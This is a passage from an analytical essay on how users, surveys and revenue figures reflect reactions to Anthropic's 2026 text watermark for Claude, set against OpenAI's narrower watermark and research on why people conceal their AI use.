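Her reply works as a defence of Anthropic, but it doesn't help a novelist whose publisher draws the wrong conclusion anyway. The underlying score is a matter of degree, and a proofread novel would normally score close to an unmarked one. The result becomes all-or-nothing when somebody sets a threshold and reports only whether the text passed. The Code allows detectors to show what proportion of a text is AI-generated and where the changes are. That would help, though estimates based on a watermark would be unreliable for short passages.

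Meyer prefers Content Credentials, which could in principle record what Claude did. The Code encourages companies to record the type of operation when AI alters existing content. That would let a writer show that Claude had only corrected the spelling. But the credentials would be lost as soon as somebody pasted the words into an email.

*Watermarks are not the solution* (Earp, 2026) introduces a paper Earp wrote with Julian Savulescu, Udo Schüklenk and Sebastian Porsdam Mann, which argues that the amount of AI-influenced text may correlate poorly with a person's intellectual contribution. Even a detector that measured Claude's share of the words perfectly would not solve this problem. If a researcher spends two years on an experiment and asks Claude to write up the results, the paper will be heavily marked. There will be no watermark in the work of someone who asks Claude for an original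 argument and rewrites it in their own words, although many universities would consider that the more serious offence.

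## Cancellations, switching and searches after the announcement

The closest thing to a public count of cancellations over the watermark is the dozens of posts on X by 14 August. Soon afterwards, Gizmodo wrote of "countless" users "claiming to have canceled", but gave no number. Business Insider interviewed four people. 凤凰网's retelling names five, one of whom had already left in July, so the interviewees are probably the other four, who left in the week of the announcement. At least three of Business Insider's four had been paying for Claude Max.

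Anthropic told Business Insider that it had seen no rise in cancellations since the announcement. It gave no figures, but it was probably telling the truth. It had sent US regulators a confidential draft of its share-sale documents on 1 June, according to *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026), so a false claim about its customers would have been reckless. But the statement covers only about four days, and none of Claude's text seems to have carried the mark yet, so even users with much to hide had no need to cancel right away.

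### How a company total can hide a loss

Anthropic had published no subscriber numbers by late April, according to *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026). The analytics company Similarweb estimated that the Claude app had 20 million monthly users at the end of February, and presumably most of them paid nothing.

Suppose, for illustration, that a million people pay for Claude and 5% of them cancel in an ordinary month. That makes about 6,700 cancellations every four days. If sixty angry people on X cancelled in that time, they would add less than 1%, which is within chance variation. If nine others cancelled without posting for each person who posted, the rise would be 9%. Anthropic would probably notice that in a steady week, but might not in a week with an outage or a rival's launch.

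A small group could cancel at a high rate without noticeably changing the total. If 10,000 of the million are freelancers whose contracts forbid AI, and a fifth of them leave over three months as the watermark reaches the models they use, that would add 2,000 cancellations to the 150,000 that would have happened anyway.

A subscriber might also react without cancelling, by keeping Claude for programming but no longer using it for prose, as the blogger Rands was preparing to do. Cancellation counts would not include this change, although it is the one we would most expect from someone worried about their writing.

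The protest could also have produced many posts while Claude lost almost no subscribers. A post on X takes a minute, most of the posters offered no proof, and anyone who cancels can subscribe again a month later. John Ennis did post proof, and in the post reproduced by Ubergizmo he predicted that leaving would be bad for his engagement. His cancellation is more believable because he expected to lose something by it.

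### Other reasons to leave

Four months earlier, Claude's users had announced cancellations over a much better-founded complaint, that Claude Code had become worse. Nolan writes that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. On 23 April it acknowledged three mistakes. On 4 March it had lowered the default effort, a change Boris Cherny had defended. A change on 26 March contained a bug that made the model repeatedly discard its reasoning during a session. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction that limited the model to 25 words between steps, which measurably hurt its code. Anthropic had fixed all three by 20 April, and it reset every subscriber's usage limits, but some customers said they had already cancelled and others said they no longer trusted the company.

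That month Anthropic also tested a pricing page that showed Claude Code as unavailable on the $20 plan. The company said the test affected about 2% of new sign-ups. Users were already complaining about outages and tighter limits at busy hours.

Someone who had stayed through all this might have left in August over one more small annoyance, and would naturally have given the latest one as the reason. Bogosavljević's decision to leave has been attributed to the watermark, but it came earlier, in July, and was over quality and access. Some of the people who left in August also cited a Wall Street Journal article, which makes it even harder to count the cancellations caused by the watermark. They may have sincerely objected to the watermark, but they might have cancelled that week without it.

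Customers' stated reasons could also undercount cancellations over the watermark. A consultant who cancels to keep clients from discovering AI use has reason to tell Anthropic, or a reporter, that the model has become worse. Nobody outside Anthropic can say which error is larger, and even Anthropic knows only the reasons customers give.

### Revenue in 2026

The spring complaints also give a rough idea of how much announced cancellations show up in Anthropic's revenue. The revenue figures below are from Blodget (2026), *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*.

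| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue, in billions of dollars | Growth on the previous quarter | Protest by users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January to March | 4.8 | | Complaints about Claude Code begin |
| April to June | 11.6 | 141% | Complaints about Claude Code peak |
| July to September | 16.8 | 45% | Watermark |

Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter when users were most openly angry about a fault the company admitted, so the cancellations that users announce are a poor guide to its total revenue.

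Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, just when it announced the watermark. Blodget thinks revenue barely grew from July to September. 赵, in *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”*, cites a calculation by the financial site ZeroHedge that monthly growth fell from about 33% to between 3.4% and 6.6% in August and September.

That calculation depends heavily on how much Anthropic earned in July. ZeroHedge's lower figure assumes 5.4 billion dollars. If Anthropic earned 5.0 billion that month, the same quarterly total implies growth of nearly 12% a month, which is still a marked slowdown.

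Cancellations by individuals can't explain the fall in monthly revenue growth, which was more than 25 percentage points on ZeroHedge's figures. One per cent of July's revenue is about 54 million dollars, or the monthly payments of 540,000 Claude Max subscribers at the starting price. Anthropic would have had to lose over 13 million Max subscribers in a month to produce that drop, which is implausible because the app had 20 million users of any kind in February.

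Revenue is also a poor measure of how many people left. In *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, Rijo (2026) reports that more than 11,900 organisations and heavy individual users each brought in at least 100,000 dollars over the year to September. One such customer brings in as much revenue as 83 people on the cheapest Max plan. Office workers who use Claude for something other than code spend far less, and Rijo reports that those on the Enterprise plan average under 75 dollars a month. If many people who mainly want help with writing had left, Anthropic's revenue would hardly have changed.

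Observers had other explanations for the slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames data retention problems with the Fable model, users' dislike of Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, OpenAI's strong rival model, Astra, and perhaps a seasonal dip. He doesn't list the watermark, but he was unlikely to, since he had dismissed the protest in August. 赵 points to falling prices per token and competition from open models.

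Anthropic later reported third-quarter revenue of 17 billion dollars and a return to an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The company's costs had jumped, so the loss is weak evidence about subscribers.

### The October filing and the older models

A company that sells shares to the public has to warn investors about what could hurt its business. Anthropic did so in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the risk section at about 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's.

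Watermarks were not among the risks in Anthropic's S-1 filing that made headlines. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, led with human extinction, the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation. Rijo summarized the filing for marketers, who had worried about the watermark in August, and listed confident wrong answers, changing usage limits and the retirement of older models as things that might hold a business back.

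Reporters could easily have passed over a sentence on watermarks in a section that long, so the coverage doesn't establish that Anthropic left them out. Even if Anthropic did mention them, that wouldn't show that customers had left, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

The watermark's timing is a bigger problem for using the third-quarter figures to judge how subscribers reacted to it. The first watermarked models came out only on 1 September, and subscribers who disliked the watermark could stay on Opus 5 for a while without losing anything. The July and August figures therefore reflect only people who left in anticipation of the watermark.

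By early December Anthropic had marked the older models too. Any customers who had been using them to avoid the watermark now had a reason to leave, but there are no signs of a second wave of cancellation posts. Stellman complained in November that people couldn't check for the watermark, and Cornelißen mainly explained the new dates to developers. This is weak evidence that most users had got used to the idea or had never cared. But people hiding their AI use would probably cancel without announcing it, and Anthropic's accounts for the last quarter of 2026 were still to come.

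### Where people said they would go

Arturo Villarroya was moving to Cursor and Grok for programming and, according to 凤凰网, to Grok Bot for organising his work and personal affairs. Vladislav Rajtmajer was looking at Chinese companies.

These choices only loosely fit a wish to escape the watermark. Code that Cursor gets from a Claude model still carries the mark. OpenAI did not yet mark text, so ChatGPT would have been the obvious choice for anyone who cared only about unmarked prose, but nobody in 凤凰网's account said they were moving to it.

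It isn't clear whether Grok or the Chinese models marked their text in August. Subscription Insider's comparison covers Google, OpenAI, Adobe and Microsoft, but not Grok or the Chinese models. Article 50(2) applies to any provider whose system people use in the EU, so a Chinese company that serves a developer in the Czech Republic has the same duty as Anthropic. The rule may have less effect in practice on models that people can download, because the provider can't control how someone else's computer samples the words. Customers who switch to Chinese models may also be doing so to save money, since 赵 describes these models as entering the market at deep discounts.

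Switching from Claude to Grok also doesn't prevent a person's posts from being labelled as AI-made. Elon Musk's X adds a "Made with AI" label to posts it judges to be AI-generated or altered. On 12 August the label appeared on White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt's resignation post, then disappeared. A watermark detector would at least have to find some evidence in the text before flagging it.

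### Interest in removing the mark

People who wanted to keep using Claude without the watermark could turn to removal tools. In *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools*, Stanciuc (2026) cites Business Insider's finding that US search interest in these tools rose 60% in a week. Stanciuc also reports that one free tool drew more than 14,000 endorsements from developers within about a week.

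The search figure can reflect demand that the cancellations miss, because searches are private and can include people who would never tell a reporter or their followers on X that they want to hide something. But the figure is relative, and a 60% rise in a rare search may still represent few people. Some of them were presumably curious about the news, and others may have wanted to remove marks from pictures.

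The endorsements are public and take one click. Developers give them to projects they find clever, agree with or might want to find again, and many never run the software. The 14,000 endorsements are hundreds of times the number of people who announced they had cancelled, but endorsers didn't have to give anything up or even be Claude customers.

People who used such a tool could not check whether it had worked, because Anthropic had not released a detector. Stanciuc notes that the popular tool came with no guarantee.

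## What surveys and experiments show about hiding AI use

The people who complained in August 2026 chose to speak up, so they are a poor guide to how many others felt the same. OpenAI, pollsters and academics had asked much larger groups related questions before Anthropic's announcement, so none of the respondents were trying to justify a cancellation.

### The watermark OpenAI kept back

By 2023, three years before the backlash against Claude's watermarks, OpenAI had a working text watermark for ChatGPT, based on Aaronson's scheme. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had debated the project for roughly two years and that the watermark had been ready for about one. "It's just a matter of pressing a button," one insider told the paper, according to OODA Loop's *There’s a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*.

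The Journal reported on two April 2023 surveys described in internal documents it had seen (quoted in Willison, 2024). In the first, which OpenAI commissioned, people around the world supported the idea of an AI detection tool by four to one. In the second, OpenAI's survey of ChatGPT users, 69% expected technology for detecting cheating to lead to false accusations, and almost 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if its text carried a watermark and a rival's did not.

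Others often left out the words about a rival when they repeated the figure. The Independent's *OpenAI has built a system that can identify text made by ChatGPT* reports that nearly 30% of users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark, without mentioning a rival. The Journal's own wording was looser elsewhere in the article. In the lines that ayjay (2024) quotes, nearly a third of "loyal ChatGPT users" would be "turned off" by the technology. But a question that mentions a rival is easier to say yes to, because somebody who barely minds a watermark might still prefer an equally good chatbot without one. "Use less" is also ambiguous, since it could mean cancelling or just using a different chatbot twice a year.

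The fear of false accusations suggested by the 69% explains the 30% only up to a point. Using ChatGPT less doesn't protect a student from a detector that wrongly flags an essay the student wrote alone, so that risk can't have been a good reason to leave. Switching to an unmarked rival protects only text that a model helped write. The users who said they would cut back may have been thinking of essays ChatGPT wrote for them, or of light edits that a teacher might mistake for something worse. Some may just have disliked the idea of a watermark.

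Aaronson, who was at OpenAI at the time, writes in his August 2026 post that its leadership decided against the watermark mostly because customers might dislike it and leave for a model without one. In January 2025, he said in Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* that every company is "leery of doing this unilaterally". He had hoped that California would force them all to act together, but the state's rules covered only audiovisual content. Willison had similarly argued in 2024 that, with several capable models on the market, a watermark would fail to stop determined cheats and would put the company that used it at a disadvantage.

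Aaronson invented the watermark and wanted it released, so he isn't a neutral witness, but his account fits the documents the Journal described.

When the Journal's story came out, OpenAI added an update to its *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) that gave different reasons and didn't mention losing customers. OpenAI wrote that the method was highly accurate and even survived local paraphrasing, but that anyone could defeat it by translating the text, rewording it with another model, or asking ChatGPT to put a special character between words and then deleting the characters. OpenAI also worried that a watermark could stigmatise AI as a writing aid for people who aren't native English speakers, and that even a low rate of false positives would add up to many errors across a large volume of text.

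These problems are all real, but they were just as real in October 2026, when OpenAI began to watermark text because EU law now required it. So they seem unlikely to be the reason OpenAI hadn't used its watermark earlier.

### What OpenAI released in October 2026

OpenAI's watermark is much narrower than Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), published on 5 October, calls text watermarking an early technology "with significant limitations". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that within weeks, text from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex would carry the mark for eligible users in the EU, on all plans. Outside the EU, nothing would change by default. Developers anywhere could switch the mark on for text they get through the API, where it is off by default. Only approved researchers and expert organisations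 could apply to use the detector.

OpenAI tested a new method called textGrain, with the detector set to flag about 1% of unmarked texts by mistake. The detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. Detection was substantially less successful for mathematics, as one would expect where there is less choice of words. Once a quarter of the words had changed, detection fell to 17%. A user in the EU can therefore hide ChatGPT's help with some patient editing.

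Anthropic had said in August that it lacked a durable way to limit its watermark to particular regions. OpenAI introduced a regional watermark anyway, saying this gave it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback". As a result, most of the world now has the choice OpenAI described to its users in 2023, with the roles reversed. Someone in Chicago or São Paulo gets a watermark when writing with Claude but, by default, doesn't get one with ChatGPT.

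### Polls on detection tools

Four days after the Journal's story, YouGov (2024) asked 12,911 American adults whether a tool that could detect AI writing would make them more or less likely to use AI to compose text. YouGov published the percentages without labels. If they follow the order of the question, 15% would be more likely to use AI, 19% would be less likely, 50% would not change, and 16% didn't know.

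On that reading, detection would discourage about one in five Americans and encourage almost as many. The second group is puzzling. Some may think AI writing would become more respectable if readers could check for it, or they may have answered carelessly.

The 19% is also hard to compare with OpenAI's 30%, because YouGov asked everyone, including people who never wrote with AI and so had nothing to cut back on. If half the sample wrote with AI at least sometimes, and everyone who answered "less likely" was in that half, then detection would have put off 38% of AI writers. The share would be well below that if many of the 19% were non-users expressing general distaste.

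The same poll asked whether AI companies should release tools that detect writing by their own AI. YouGov reports 60%, 16% and 24%, presumably for yes, no and don't know. That is close to four to one in favour, the same ratio as in OpenAI's worldwide survey sixteen months earlier.

This support is compatible with the reluctance of ChatGPT's users. Most people read far more than they write, and they'd like to know about AI use as readers, though they may feel differently when they are the ones writing. Cawley (2026), in *Half of adults admit they would publish work created mainly by AI*, reported on 2 August, the day the EU's marking duty began, that half of adults would publish work made mainly by AI without saying so, although they believed other people should say so. That percentage depends heavily on how the question was put and to whom, so it deserves less weight than YouGov's, but the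 double standard is believable.

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have polled a representative sample about Claude's watermark itself. The August newsletter polls reached people who were already following the argument.

### Concealment at work

*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, has the largest sample of any study on hidden AI use at work. Nicole Gillespie, Steve Lockey and their colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, beginning in November 2024, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. More than 32,000 of them were workers, and 58% of employees said they intentionally used AI at work, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*.

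The most commonly quoted figure is that 57% of employees hide their use of AI. HCAMag's *Workers admit to hiding use of AI in their work* reports that 57% globally, and 51% in Australia, were not transparent about their AI use or avoided revealing it when they completed work. This broader wording covers a consultant who tells a client that no AI was involved, and perhaps also an office worker who had a chatbot tidy up a routine email and didn't think to mention it, just as few people mention using a spellchecker.

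The 57% also probably refers only to employees who use AI, since the others have nothing to reveal. If so, it amounts to about a third of all the workers surveyed (57% of 58%). That is still a large number of people, and the few dozen who announced cancellations on X seem to be a very small share of those who want to keep their AI use private.

HCAMag also reports that 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke the rules. If this figure describes the same Australian workers as the 51%, then at least 7% hid their AI use without admitting to any breach, since at most 44% could have done both. The true share is presumably higher, because some people break AI rules openly. Calculating it would require knowing how many people did both.

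Eight months before its own watermark, Anthropic (2025) used an AI interviewer to question 1,250 professionals about their work. The Decoder reports that the interviews lasted ten to fifteen minutes and covered 1,000 workers from various industries, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. It says many of the creatives hid their AI use from colleagues. Among the workers from various industries, 69% mentioned the social stigma of using AI at work. One fact-checker told nobody about their own methods and kept quiet when a colleague said they hated AI.

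People who mention stigma may not have experienced it themselves, and people who agree to be interviewed by an AI are probably more comfortable with AI than most. But the interviews include people's own explanations of why they don't disclose their AI use, which the big survey lacks. Anthropic is unlikely to have been surprised in August that some of its customers didn't want their AI use to be traceable.

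### Concealment by students

The August interviews included almost no students, but in February 2025 the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, published a survey of 1,041 full-time undergraduates. Of these, 92% used AI in some form and 88% had used it for assessed work. They mostly asked it to explain concepts, summarise articles or suggest ideas. Only 18% had put AI-generated text directly into their work, and a watermark would matter most for these students.

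About half of the students said the risk of being accused of misconduct put them off using AI, yet nearly all of them used it. Some presumably used it less than they would have liked, or only in ways they considered safe. Still, this result is a reason for caution with any survey in which people say detection would change what they do.

Both student figures rely on students admitting to something their university might punish. Even in an anonymous survey, some will have falsely answered no, so 18% is better read as a minimum.

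### The penalty for using AI

In four experiments with more than 4,400 participants, Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll of Duke University tested whether people are right to expect disapproval for using AI. They published the results in the journal *PNAS* in 2025.

In the first experiment, participants imagined doing a task at work with either an AI tool or ordinary software. Those who imagined using AI expected others to think them lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and they were less willing to tell their manager or colleagues about it. In the second, other participants read descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from another source, or no help. As the first group had expected, these participants judged the AI users to be lazier and less competent than the other employees, including those who had help from another source.

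The third experiment simulated hiring. Managers who didn't use AI were less likely to choose a candidate who used it regularly, while managers who often used AI tended to prefer that candidate. In the fourth experiment, the penalty for using AI shrank when AI was clearly useful for the job.

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, of the University of Arizona, studied trust rather than competence in thirteen experiments with more than 5,000 people, also published in 2025. Participants trusted people who disclosed that they had used AI less than people who said nothing. Students trusted a professor about 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors' trust in a company fell by 18% when it disclosed AI use in its advertising, and clients' trust in a graphic designer fell by 20%. The phrasing of the disclosure made little difference, as did whether it was voluntary.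 Trust also fell among people with a favourable view of technology, but by less.

Most of these participants were judging strangers they knew very little about, so one sentence about AI had an unusually large influence. An editor who has worked with a writer for ten years has plenty of other evidence. The effect is probably smaller in real offices, though nothing in the experiments suggests that it disappears.

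The most important result for the watermark also comes from Schilke and Reimann, who found that trust fell further when a third party exposed someone's AI use than when the person disclosed it. Whether hiding AI use preserves more trust therefore depends on the chance of exposure. If exposure reduced trust one and a half times as much as disclosure (a made-up ratio), hiding would preserve more trust on average as long as the chance of exposure was below two in three. If exposure reduced trust three times as much, the chance would have to be below one in three.

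Clients and employers couldn't use the detector in 2026, so the watermark hardly changed the chance of being found out and gave most people little new reason to be open about using AI. If access widens, self-interested people who have used Claude legitimately would do better to say so before someone detects it. People whose use was against the rules can't do that without admitting the breach.

### Two readings of concealment

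All this evidence fits two explanations of why people hide AI use. They may be breaking a rule or taking credit for work they didn't do, or they may be doing something allowed and hiding it because other people would unfairly think less of them.

Some findings clearly support the first explanation. The 44% who admitted breaking the rules have an obvious reason to hide it, and so do many of the students who pasted in generated text. One of Aaronson's readers guessed that about 80% of people who use language models want to get away with plagiarising them. No data supports that number, but some people do have that attitude.

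The experiments are the best evidence for the second reading. Participants in Reif, Larrick and Soll's experiments marked down employees even though none of those described had cheated. The interviews with professionals also support this reading, and OpenAI's worry about non-native English speakers is consistent with it. Monash Lens gives the example of a researcher who asks Claude to put hard-won ideas into fluent English. The paper would carry the same watermark as a list of productivity tips that Claude wrote from scratch.

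Experiments can't settle whether a penalty is *unfair*, however. Calling a colleague lazy for using a tool that everyone is allowed to use does seem unfair. It seems less unfair for a reader to feel cheated after paying for a novelist's own sentences and getting Claude's, even if no rule forbade them. Monash Lens sensibly suggests asking whose ideas, perspectives and values are driving the writing, but no survey here asked that. The 57% therefore includes an unknown mixture of people hiding harmless uses, such as proofreading, and people hiding forbidden shortcuts, and often the same person will hide both.

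If people hide AI use mainly because they fear prejudice, they should become more open as more of their colleagues and managers use AI, since managers in the hiring experiment who frequently used AI did not penalise it. If they hide it mainly to claim credit for the work, wider use shouldn't make them much more open, because a student gains from submitting a ghostwritten essay only while the reader believes the student wrote it.

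Whether students want to hide AI use can depend on the rules. In a comment on Aaronson's post, Mahesh Balan described a plan at Claremont Graduate University in California to have students use a university-run model for their programming and research assignments. The university intends to watermark the model's output to check that students' work came from it and not from another model, so students under this plan would want the watermark to be found.

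A third group fears detectors but doesn't want undetectable AI writing. One of Aaronson's readers ran a children's book by their wife through Pangram, which labelled large parts of it as AI-generated, including the whole first chapter. The reader insisted that this was wrong and feared that a literary agent would reject the book because of it. In a survey such as OpenAI's, where 69% expected false accusations, such people's answers can look much like those of people who want to hide their AI use.

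### What people say and what they do

In 2023, OpenAI asked its users how they would react if their chatbot had a watermark and a competitor's didn't. Claude's users faced a similar situation in August 2026. Anthropic reported that cancellations hadn't risen, which it could not honestly have done if close to 30% of users had cancelled in the first week.

This doesn't prove the 2023 answers wrong, because "use less" is a weaker promise than "cancel", most of Claude's users may not have heard the news, and the mark was not yet in their text. But it is easier to tell a survey that you would punish a company than to move your files, habits and unfinished projects to another service, so the share who would leave is probably much smaller than the share who said they would use ChatGPT less.

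The surveys are likely to overstate how many customers would abandon a watermarked model and to understate how many would rather nobody knew they used one. The Melbourne survey asked about things people had already done, which is usually better evidence than a prediction, but somebody who hides AI use from an employer may also hide it from a pollster.

OpenAI's own conduct also suggests that it thought its customers would care about a watermark. It had its survey, and presumably far more data on its users than anyone outside the company, and it left a finished watermarking tool unused for about three years. When the law required a watermark, OpenAI turned it on by default only where the law applied. It can now measure demand directly by counting how many developers switch the watermark on, since every developer who uses its API can choose whether to have it.
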